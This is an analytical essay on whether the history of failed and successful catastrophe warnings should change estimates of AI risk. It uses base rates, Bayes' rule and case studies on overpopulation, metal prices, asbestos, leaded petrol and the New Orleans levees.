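# Using the record of past catastrophe warnings to judge claims about AI risk

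## The argument from past warnings and the probability it uses

The argument from past warnings is a common reason for doubting that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. The reasoning is that people have often predicted disasters that did not happen, so the present prediction will probably fail too. Bailey summarizes the argument in the subtitle of *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023): "Doomsayers have a long track record of being wrong."

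In autumn 2026 sceptics used this argument against some unusually blunt claims. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This was his personal view, and he later added that the risk from today's models remains low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called the figure "not unreasonable" on British television the same day, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. A political scientist, Mueller (2026), replied nine days later in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*,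 comparing the 10% figure with older forecasts by eminent people. A British prime minister had expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau believed that a strategic nuclear war was coming and that nothing could prevent it.

People in this dispute appeal to three records. Sceptics cite failed alarms about population and resources. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) places forecasts of AI doom in a line that goes back to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Their opponents cite hazard warnings that proved right, such as the one about the hole in the ozone layer. Others cite assurances that proved wrong from builders (the people, companies or agencies that design or run a technology), usually NASA's confidence in the Space Shuttle before the *Challenger* accident of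 1986. Either side can use any of these records. For example, a commenter on *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post that argues against the sceptics, recalled generations of promoters who had promised, nearly always wrongly, that their machine was safe or would not fail. The commenter found this reassuring, reasoning that machines break down early and that a rogue AI would probably break down too.

Few of the participants treat the record as proof. *Memetic Judo #1* grants that the induction counts for something but calls it weak. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, hold that using the past to support scepticism "stands on shaky ground". On the sceptical side, Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) concedes that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which deserves separate evaluation. So the participants disagree mostly about how much weight to give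 the record, which is a question about probability.

### Base rates and the choice of comparison

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The base rate is the share of those cases that had that outcome. If 2 in 100 past technologies proved dangerous, the base rate of danger is 2%. Someone who knows nothing else about a new technology might then take 2% as their prior, the probability they give to a claim before weighing the evidence specific to it.

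Estimating from the record of similar cases is called taking the outside view, and estimating from the details of the case itself is called taking the inside view. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew this distinction in their work on planning. People tend to underestimate how long their own project will take when they work from its plan, and using the record of comparable projects would have corrected the error.

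The argument from past warnings takes an outside view of AI risk, and it is stronger if the inside view provides little evidence. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thinks this is the case for extinction. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he calls forecasts of extinction by AI "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. If he is right, there is almost no evidence to move the estimate away from the prior, so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of reference class.

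Writers choose different classes of past warnings. Mueller draws his cases largely from forecasts of war. TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* draws on scares about self-replicating nanomachines that consume the biosphere ("grey goo"), genetically modified food and the first electronic computers. Will Petillo, in a contribution to *Memetic Judo #1*, kept only predictions of doom that a large share of the relevant experts had supported, which left four. He scored a Malthusian food crisis as false, the ozone hole and nuclear war as real dangers that cooperation averted, and climate change as probably real. Narrowing the class in this way changes the record from nearly all false to mostly true. Petillo admits that he worked from memory and that his scoring is subjective, so his four cases cannot supply a base rate, but they show how much the result depends on which warnings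 are counted. The TechCentral.ie columnist, who sides with the sceptics, concedes that alarms from AI's own architects are something new, so a class of warnings from outsiders may fit AI badly.

### Bayes' rule and the table of warnings

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a prior. It is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the notation of Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem*, with H for the claim and e for the evidence:

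$$O(H \mid e) = L(e \mid H) \times O(H)$$

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* explains this with a medical test that is positive for many sick people and some healthy ones. A warning is much like such a test, because people warn of many real dangers and some false ones.

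Suppose history contains 1,000 technologies, of which 20 are dangerous. People warn about 18 of those 20 and 98 of the 980 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Nobody warned | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 98 are false alarms, warnings of a danger that was not real. The 2 are missed hazards, here meaning real dangers that nobody warned of. The term also covers real dangers whose warnings nobody acted on, which would be among the 18. Recall, the share of real dangers that someone warned of, is 18 in 20, or 90%. Precision, the share of warnings that prove true, is 18 in 116, or about 16%.

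In this history, 98 of the 116 warnings were false alarms, so a sceptic is right to expect the next warning to be false. But a warning still raises the probability that a given technology is dangerous from 2% to about 16%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. People warn about 90% of the dangerous technologies and 10% of the harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 9, and odds of 1 to 49 become 9 to 49. The absence of a warning is also evidence, since only 2 of the 884 technologies without one are dangerous, about 0.2%. Each warning can therefore be good evidence even though most warnings are false. Whether a 16% chance justifies a precaution then depends on the size of the harm and the burden of the precaution.

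Precision means little unless one compares it with the base rate, which a list of failed warnings does not contain. Suppose instead that 155 of the 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and that people still issue 116 warnings, of which 18 are true. Precision is still 16%, but the warnings now cover about 12% of the dangerous technologies and about 12% of the harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a warning carries no information. Someone who has only the list of warnings cannot tell the two histories apart. To do so, they would need a sampling frame (the full list of cases from which one draws a sample) that includes the technologies nobody warned about.

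People can also easily count a warning twice or not at all. Someone who uses "technologies" as the reference class starts at 2%, then multiplies the odds by 9 to account for the warning, which gives 16%. If the reference class is instead "technologies that drew a warning", the starting probability is already 16% because every technology in the class drew one. Multiplying those odds by 9 would count the warning twice, and stopping at 2% in the first case would leave it out.

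Other evidence can still change the result. Suppose engineers find a way the harm could happen, and such a finding is five times more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. This mechanism-specific evidence raises the odds from 9:49 to 45:49, a probability of about 48%. Multiplying the odds by five assumes that, among both dangerous and harmless technologies, the finding is no more common where someone has warned. If the finding prompted the warning, it may screen the warning off, meaning the warning adds no further evidence once the finding is known.

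Many real warnings also differ from the invented ones in that they come with a probability. Mueller complains that if humanity is still here in a decade, the people who said 10% can claim to have been "90 percent right". Survival would indeed be only weak evidence against them. Suppose someone starts out giving equal odds to Hubinger's figure (taken as exactly 10%) and to no risk at all. Ten years of survival are 0.9 times as probable under a 10% risk as under zero risk, so this person's confidence in the 10% figure falls only from 50% to about 47%. A long run of such warnings would be a better test. If twenty independent dangers each carried a true 10% chance of disaster, all twenty would pass without one only about 12% of the time. Morgenthau's forecast allowed a much smaller chance that the disaster wouldn't happen, so its failure counts heavily even on its own. A tally that gives every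 failed prediction the same weight misses this difference.

### Local harm, mass death and extinction

Warnings also differ in the size of the harm, from a local disaster such as a factory explosion to mass death or human extinction. People often quote the estimates that circulated in autumn 2026 together, though they are for harms of different sizes.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, gives a probability that everyone will die, adding that he is "not claiming precision". Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the safety group Redwood Research, makes a wider claim that covers enslavement and the side effects of wars or released bioweapons as well as death. Wennerberg (2026) quotes him at length in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* *One of AI's most careful thinkers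 finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. His figure is for a takeover by AI systems, which some people might survive. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports a study in which 89 "superforecasters", people with a better than average record of prediction, gave much lower numbers.

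| Who | Event | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | over 10% | next decade |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | about 50% | none given |
| Shlegeris | Death, enslavement or collateral damage ends normal life | "maybe 20%" | within a year |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can | about a coin flip | none given |
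| Superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2.1% | by 2100 |
| Superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 0.38% | by 2100 |

The last two rows come from the same study. Extinction cannot be more probable than the death of at least a tenth of humanity, because it is one way that could happen, and these forecasters put the probability of extinction at less than a fifth of the larger figure. Loose wording hides such differences. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, observed that some people speak of losing control as a euphemism for total extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. Reports can also get dates wrong. The Irish Times attached Hubinger's 10% to 2030, but he had written "within the next decade".

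The record of warnings about harms of one size may be poor evidence about warnings of another size. Ehrlich warned of famine, which is mass death with survivors. The failure of his prediction is evidence about forecasts of famine, and perhaps about people who extrapolate exponential curves, but it is weaker evidence about extinction. Similarly, a correct warning about a chemical in one factory adds little to the credibility of someone who expects humanity to end. Local harms are common enough that people have seen many warnings come true and many others fail. But nobody can have seen a human extinction, so anyone who checks a past prediction that humanity would be extinct by now will find that it was wrong. This bias is called anthropic selection, and it arises because only worlds with surviving observers can be observed from within.

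The positions differ on how to fill in the table of warnings and what to conclude from it. One question is which cases belong in the sample, given that the famous failures are easy to remember and the technologies that alarmed nobody are not. Another is whether a disaster that people prevented counts as a success for the warning, since it can leave the same uneventful history as a false alarm. The positions also differ on how much survivors can learn from having survived, whether any class of past cases, whether of prophets, hazards or builders, resembles AI closely enough to supply a prior, and how strong the evidence about the danger from AI must be before it outweighs the record.

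## The view that catastrophe warnings usually fail

Sceptics draw most of their examples from forecasts about population and natural resources. Well-known scientists made these forecasts, backed them with curves and models, and often attached dates, so anyone can check them.

The reasoning goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow exponentially (2, 4, 8) while the food supply grows by fixed steps (2, 4, 6), so that eventually there are more people than the land can feed. Malthus soon began revising the formula, as Michael Fumento points out in RealClearMarkets, but later forecasters kept contrasting something that grows exponentially with something that doesn't.

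### Forecasts of overpopulation

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors forecast in the journal *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026. Von Foerster expected technology to keep people fed and thought that crowding would kill them instead, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The date came from an assumption about growth. A population that grows at a constant rate doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. Von Foerster assumed that the growth rate itself rises with population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In simplified form, the population N in year t is

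$$N(t) = \frac{C}{T - t}$$

where T is the final date and C is a constant. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, 67 years before T. The formula then gives 6 billion in 1993, when half that time remained, and 12 billion in 2010, when a quarter remained. The true figures were about 5.6 billion and 7 billion, and about 8.3 billion people were alive when the date arrived. The curve stayed roughly right for three decades, even though the growth rate had begun to fall by about 1970.

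The American biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Later printings extended the period to the 1980s. After Ehrlich died in March 2026, several articles compared his forecasts with the outcomes, among them one by Fumento, the Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) and Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026).

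| Ehrlich's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s (1968) | The undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37% in 1969–71 to 8.2% in 2024 |
| The world death rate rises substantially (1968) | It fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023 |
| US life expectancy drops to 42 years by 1980 (1969) | It was about 74 in 1980 |
| The planet loses its capacity to support humanity within 15 years (1970) | World population has more than doubled since 1968 |
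| England has an even chance of not existing in 2000 (1971) | England still exists |

Ehrlich's remark about England was a bet at even odds, so its failure does little to discredit him. The failure of his famine forecast is far more damaging because he, like Morgenthau in his forecast of nuclear war, presented the disaster as unavoidable. His defenders say he was a prophet whose warning people heeded, but the Los Angeles Times rejects this because he had said that even the best policies could not avert mass deaths. He cannot claim that this was a prevented disaster, meaning a real danger that failed to materialise because people acted on the warning, after saying that no action would work.

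However, most of the five forecasts in the table assumed that supplies could not keep pace with population. They failed together because that assumption was wrong, so the table is closer to a record of one independent failure than of five.

The premise was wrong about both food and population. Plant breeders developed high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, and farmers grew them with more fertiliser and irrigation. Food per person has risen by more than a third since the 1960s, according to Reason. People also began having fewer children. Ben Wattenberg, an American commentator, pointed out in 1970 that birth rates were falling while Ehrlich was writing about their rise. More than half of all countries now have fertility below 2.1 births per woman, roughly the level that keeps a population stable. The United Nations expects world population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080.

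Wattenberg's objection matters because he did not need hindsight to make it. He checked one of Ehrlich's inputs against data that already existed. This gave him evidence about the mechanism behind Ehrlich's forecast, which was a good reason to doubt it regardless of how earlier catastrophe warnings had turned out.

Sceptics also stress the harm that people did in response to the alarm about overpopulation. Ehrlich favoured compulsory population control if voluntary methods failed. According to the journalist Charles Mann, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, several Asian and North African countries tied health workers' pay to the number of contraceptive devices they inserted, and population control programmes in others sterilised millions of people, often by coercion. A false alarm can therefore lead to serious harm, which weakens the reply that precautions against a small chance of disaster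 are worth taking because they have little downside.

### *The Limits to Growth* and its model

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. The team went beyond projecting single trends and built a computer model, World3, that links population, food, industrial capital, non-renewable resources and pollution.

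In the model, factories produce goods and more factories, so industrial capital grows exponentially and uses resources ever faster. Once the best deposits are gone, extracting the rest takes a growing share of capital, which leaves less for replacing worn-out machines. When machines wear out faster than industry replaces them, industrial output shrinks. Agriculture depends on fertiliser and machinery, so it shrinks too, and deaths rise. Delays make the fall steeper, because a young population keeps growing for decades after families become smaller, and pollution does some of its damage years after its release. The modellers called this pattern overshoot and collapse. In some runs with more resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

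Extra resources help less than one might expect if use keeps growing. Suppose the reserves of a metal would last s years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a rate r per year. They then last

$$\frac{\ln(1 + rs)}{r}$$

years. With s at 400 and r at 3%, that is about 85 years. Five times the reserves would last about 137 years, so a huge discovery buys only about half a century.

The book's critics reply that rising prices limit the growth in resource use. Palladium counts the book among the failures and notes that food, metals and fossil fuels are far more abundant now than when the book appeared. It adds that industry learned to clean up its pollution with scrubbers, treatment plants and lined landfills. But most wealthy countries made these measures compulsory in the 1970s, so people may have prevented some of the pollution the book warned of, as with the ozone hole.

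Defenders of the book reply that it offered scenarios and that its dates were later than Ehrlich's. The team varied the assumptions from run to run and concluded that food, industry and eventually population would decline within the 21st century if societies kept pursuing growth. In the scenario without major policy changes, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to Andrew Curry in Resilience. Abundance in 2000 is no evidence against that scenario, because output in it was still rising then.

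Researchers have compared the model with data several times. Graham Turner found that history most closely followed a scenario that ended in collapse. Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios with the data in *Update to limits to growth*. In the two that fitted best, growth in welfare, food and industrial production stopped within about a decade, but only one went on to collapse. The scenario that had fitted best in earlier comparisons was not one of these two. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) instead adjusted the model's inputs to match the data. Their version still collapses in the coming decade, but its peaks are higher and come a few years later than in the original.

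These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. Herrington's four scenarios separate clearly only after 2020, so earlier data are about equally likely whether or not collapse is coming. Nebel and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the structure that produces overshoot, so their result does not test that structure. A sceptic may also notice that the peaks have moved into the future again. The scenario without policy changes should stay unscored for now, so sceptics cannot yet count it as a false alarm.

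### The bet over metal prices

The economist Julian Simon argued that when a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to look for more of it, use less of it or find a substitute. Kerosene, for example, replaced whale oil in lamps. He therefore expected raw materials to become cheaper in the long run. To settle part of the dispute sooner, he invited Ehrlich to test this prediction by choosing any materials and any date more than a year away.

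Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet, dated 29 September 1980, was on a $1,000 basket holding $200 of each metal. If the basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. In real terms, all five metals became cheaper and the basket lost about 58% of its value. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990.

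Many people have taken this result as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, and 59.5% of the 84 periods of 25 years. The decade of the actual bet was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich, and commodity prices were unusually high when it began in 1980. Even Fumento, who thinks Ehrlich was wrong about nearly everything, concedes that Ehrlich would have done much better with a bet from 1970 to 1980.

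Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski reached a similar result in *Better lucky than good* (2022), which treats the bet as a financial contract. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) reports that in their simulations of repeated bets, Simon wins 37% of the time and Ehrlich 63%.

But the reruns do not show that Ehrlich was right about scarcity either. The 99 periods overlap, so a single boom in metal prices affects many of them, and the data end in 2008, after a very large boom. The century contains only about ten separate decades, and if each were a coin toss, Ehrlich would win at least six of the ten about 38% of the time. In an earlier study that looked only at separate decades, McClintick and Emmett found that Simon would have won five of the ten by large margins, and would also have won a bet over the whole century. One ten-year bet on five prices is weak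 evidence about long-run scarcity, and even weaker evidence about famine.

Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed 15 further bets in 1995, and Simon refused them all. Caplan's *Truth Serum* describes a later study by Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak that worked out who would have won. Over the proposed ten years, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 and Simon one, with three impossible to decide. Many of these bets were about conditions such as cropland per person and catches of wild fish. Simon had wanted to bet on human welfare, and he would have won nearly every bet on the measures he preferred. Life expectancy, for instance, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018.

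This comparison is probably more useful than the famous bet. Ehrlich was often right that some condition would get worse but wrong that it would lead to catastrophe for people. The sceptics' argument is strongest on the second point, because forecasters tend to project a harmful trend without accounting for what people will do about it.

### Applying the pattern to AI

In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron writes that catastrophic predictions about new technologies "overestimate harms and underestimate adaptation". But his examples fit the claim poorly. Only two of the six are alarms: a 1946 warning from Einstein's committee of atomic scientists that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation, and the 1960s panic over automation. In the other four, experts wrongly dismissed a technology. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, for example, said the iPhone had no chance of gaining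 significant market share. These four cases are a reason to take forecasts of powerful AI more seriously, because they show people underestimating new technology.

Adaptation also needs time and the ability to correct mistakes. Farmers could raise yields over decades, and each bad harvest gave them another reason to. Whether people could adapt to a dangerous AI system the same way depends on how fast the harm would come and whether they would keep control. The history of food and metals cannot show either.

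In the April 2026 Palladium essay, Ben Landau-Taylor puts more weight on the public's appetite for stories about the end of the world. On his account, intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, usually reasoning soundly from their assumptions. Some of them then paint a vivid picture of this happening within a decade or two, with weaker support. Journalists, activists and novelists spread the picture without the caveats. People wait 20 or 30 years and then lose interest, and nobody announces that the danger has passed. He thinks warnings about AI are following the same course, with an unjustified leap from "possible in principle" to "soon".

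James Lewis makes a similar case in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, and says that commentators and companies have learned to win audiences with frightening stories. One of his examples is doubtful. He counts as a failure a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, because he puts Covid-19 deaths at 7 million. That is roughly the number countries reported, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was much closer to the truth than he allows.

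Lewis and Miron also disagree about nuclear weapons. Miron counts warnings about them as a failed alarm because civilisation survived. Lewis, who is just as dismissive of AI risk, calls nuclear war the one technological danger that really threatened human existence.

Sceptics add that forecasters of doom face no penalty for being wrong. The New York Times obituary called Ehrlich's predictions "premature". In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objects to a tribute in a leading scientific journal that called him a visionary. According to The Western Journal's *Paul Ehrlich's 'Population Bomb' Failure Shows the Dangers of Scientific Alarmism*, Ehrlich conceded in 2009 that his book had flaws and added that science never produces certainty. If forecasters suffer little for a failed alarm and gain fame for a frightening one, they will probably issue too many.

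The columns published after Ehrlich's death were mainly about population, but the comparison with AI soon followed. In September 2026, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* put Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation next to a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The editors wrote that they would be concerned if they had not heard countless such predictions before.

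Suppose all of this is right, and the demand for doom leads people to warn about harmless technologies as often as dangerous ones. In the invented history of 1,000 technologies, a warning would then leave the probability of danger at the base rate of 2%. It would lower the probability only if people warned about harmless technologies more often than dangerous ones. An explanation of why people raise false alarms can therefore be a reason to disregard a warning, but not to treat it as evidence of safety. A sceptic who puts the probability below 2% needs another argument.

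Recht, writing in November 2026, also compares AI forecasts with those of Ehrlich and World3, and complains that charts and simulations make guesses look objective. But he adds a different argument, that forecasts of AI doom are "design documents, not forecasts", because their authors assemble them from what engineers, executives and investors say they intend to build. Companies then spend enormous sums to carry out those plans.

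This weakens the comparison with Ehrlich. Nobody in 1968 was investing to bring about famine, and the people whose behaviour he extrapolated had good reason to change it. If companies are paying to keep AI improving, a forecast of more capable AI is more likely to come true than one that only extends a trend. Whether those systems will kill people still depends on how they behave and what people do about it. Recht ends by saying that the technologists' desires are what should scare us, so he does not offer his argument as reassurance.

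### Whether every new technology caused such fears

The broadest version of the sceptics' claim comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist. In June 2023 he published an essay on the website of his firm, a16z, against what he called a moral panic over AI (Guzman 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*). He writes that "every new technology that matters", including electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet, has set off a panic in which people believed it would destroy the world, society or both. He compares people who worry about AI to millenarian cults, which await a total transformation of the world, and asks what observation would prove them wrong. He concedes that a panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that lists of past panics show anything about AI at all.

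Sarah Guo, another investor, went further at a New York Times conference and said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. If she were right, such warnings would be nearly worthless as evidence.

The history of the railways does not support her claim. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain and cause outbreaks of madness, and newspapers spread the idea. This was a false alarm about harm to passengers, and there is no sign of a serious argument that trains would end the world.

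Fears about electricity were also local, and some were justified. In 1889, after other fatal accidents, a lineman named John Feeks died in public view among New York's overhead wires, and residents demanded that companies bury the cables. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to persuade people that his rival's alternating current was deadly. He exaggerated the difference between the two systems, but high-voltage wires above a street could kill people.

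Landau-Taylor, though a sceptic himself, agrees on this point in Palladium. He finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, or when trains, mass production and electric light entered daily life from the 1860s. The nearest case was the "coal question", the worry that industry would end when the coal ran out, but only intellectuals shared it. He dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War, when people came to expect increasingly powerful weapons to destroy civilisation.

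People have predicted the end of civilisation for only some technologies. In the table of 1,000, railways and electric light belong among the harmless technologies that drew no such warning. If Andreessen's claim were true, that cell would be empty. The more technologies that cell contains, the more a warning should raise the probability of danger.

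## The view that warnings of specific hazards were often right and ignored

People who take warnings about AI seriously often answer the sceptics by citing asbestos, leaded petrol and other hazards that someone described correctly decades before anyone did much about them. On this view, the famous failures were extrapolations about humanity as a whole, while the successful warnings described how a particular material or structure would hurt people. The companies and officials who would have had to pay for a remedy usually dismissed these successful warnings. If so, dismissal by an industry or government today is little reason to think a warning false.

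The European Environment Agency compiled the best-known collection of such cases in a 2001 report and its 2013 sequel, *Late lessons from early warnings*.

### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring the workers who breathed it. Doctors had already attributed cases of lung damage to the work, and the government's medical inspector had seen under a microscope that the dust particles were sharp and jagged, like glass. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the 2001 report, that officials ignored Deane's warning, although nobody had refuted it.

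A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease, who said the nine other people in his workroom had all died at around thirty. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906 but added that factories were now taking steps to control the dust. The inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and nobody checked the nine deaths. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

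The British government finally commissioned a proper study, published in 1930. Among 363 workers, it found asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years and in none of those with less than four years' exposure. Dust regulations followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions by 1968. *Too little too late*, a history of these regulations, reports that historians broadly agree the rules came long after people understood the hazards. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, a century after Deane's report.

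Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the EU over the following decades. Most would be from mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that researchers firmly linked to asbestos only in the 1960s. Deane didn't know about this risk, so she understated the danger in her warning.

She did foresee one reason people would doubt the danger. She wrote that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it, and that only comparative mortality figures could show what had happened to the rest. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the healthy retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party.

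### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to add tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. In October 1922 a chemistry professor, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service of a "serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. When the Surgeon General asked the company whether it had considered this, its chemist Thomas Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter in the 2013 report, describes what happened next.

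By late 1924 about a dozen workers who made the lead additive for petrol had died, some after violent hallucinations. The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925, where Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Industry speakers blamed the deaths on the workers' carelessness and said conditions in the street were different. A committee of scientists then studied 252 people for seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban but urged the government to continue the research. The government never did, and for the next 40 years the additive's makers paid for all the studies of it.

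By 1937 at least 70% of American petrol contained lead, as Henderson had predicted. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people's lead levels were far from natural, and he and his colleagues found that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered reductions in 1973, and the phase-out ended in 1995, 73 years after Clark's warning. Health was only part of the reason for the phase-out. General Motors had already turned against leaded petrol in 1970, because lead ruins the catalytic converters it needed to meet new pollution limits.

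The harm from lead is harder to count than deaths from asbestos. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000. Researchers associate the decline with a gain of five or six points in the population's average IQ, worth $100 billion to $300 billion for each year's births. Some of the decline came from removing lead from food cans and house paint. Needleman did some of the main research on lead and IQ, so he took part in the dispute he describes.

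One argument for the safety of leaded petrol resembles the sceptics' argument about AI. Emery Hayhurst, a state health official and paid consultant to the additive's manufacturer, said that if the petrol were dangerous, 27 months of public use should have produced some poisonings. The strength of this argument depends on how soon the harm would show. Suppose the initial probability of danger is 50%. If a real danger had a 90% chance of becoming visible within 27 months, seeing no harm in that time would cut the probability to about 9%. If the chance was only 5%, because the damage is slow and hard to see, the probability would fall to about 49%. Likewise, how much the years since the first warnings about AI count against those warnings depends on how likely the harm was to have appeared by now.

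### How the cases reached the collection

These two histories refute the claim that alarms about new technology are always false. They cannot show how often such alarms are true, because the editors chose cases in which harm had followed. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of its cases are real hazards where nobody acted on the warnings. It chose topics with advice from its scientific committee and from an academy that Irving Selikoff, a leading asbestos researcher, had helped to found.

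In the invented history of 1,000 technologies, someone warned about 18 dangerous technologies and 98 harmless ones. These cases all come from the 18, while the sceptics draw theirs from the 98. Combining the two lists would not give the precision of warnings, because nobody knows what share of each group the lists contain.

*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) says that its editors looked for false alarms and found no good examples. Maynard, in a review of the same title, called this "a very odd statement". When a regulator bans a harmless chemical, people rarely learn that it was harmless. He suspected that companies wrongly reject many drugs after worrying laboratory results, and concluded that nobody knows how often regulators get things right. A chapter in the 2013 report calls false alarms rare, but his objection applies to that claim too.

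### The New Orleans levees

Before Hurricane Katrina, several people forecast in some detail what a storm would do to New Orleans. *In Harm's Way* (McQuaid and Schleifstein, 2002) explained that the land under the city's levees was sinking and that water that got in would be unable to drain away. The article opened a five-part series in the local newspaper, The Times-Picayune, in June 2002. Schleifstein recalls that one editor had called the proposal "disaster porn". The Army Corps of Engineers thought there was only a remote chance of water topping the levees but admitted that its estimate used 40-year-old calculations. The newspaper's own modelling suggested that the risk to some areas was greater.

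Ivor van Heerden, a hurricane researcher at Louisiana State University, had been modelling hurricane flooding in New Orleans since 2001. On 29 October 2004 he said that a slow-moving hurricane of Category 3 or higher would leave 17 to 20 feet of standing water in the city, according to NOVA's *The Man Who Knew*. Ten months later Katrina flooded 85% of greater New Orleans and killed more than 1,000 people, as van Heerden (2005) describes in *How New Orleans Flooded*.

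Officials knew about the danger of a storm like Hurricane Katrina before it struck. In 1999, planners first proposed an exercise to prepare for one, but it did not take place until July 2004, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had reduced its scope to save money. According to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), FEMA's director, the governor and the mayor did not take part. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) reports that, in the scenario, a storm surge topped the levees and the hurricane destroyed at least 500,000 buildings. CBS News found that nobody put the resulting plan into effect when Katrina came.

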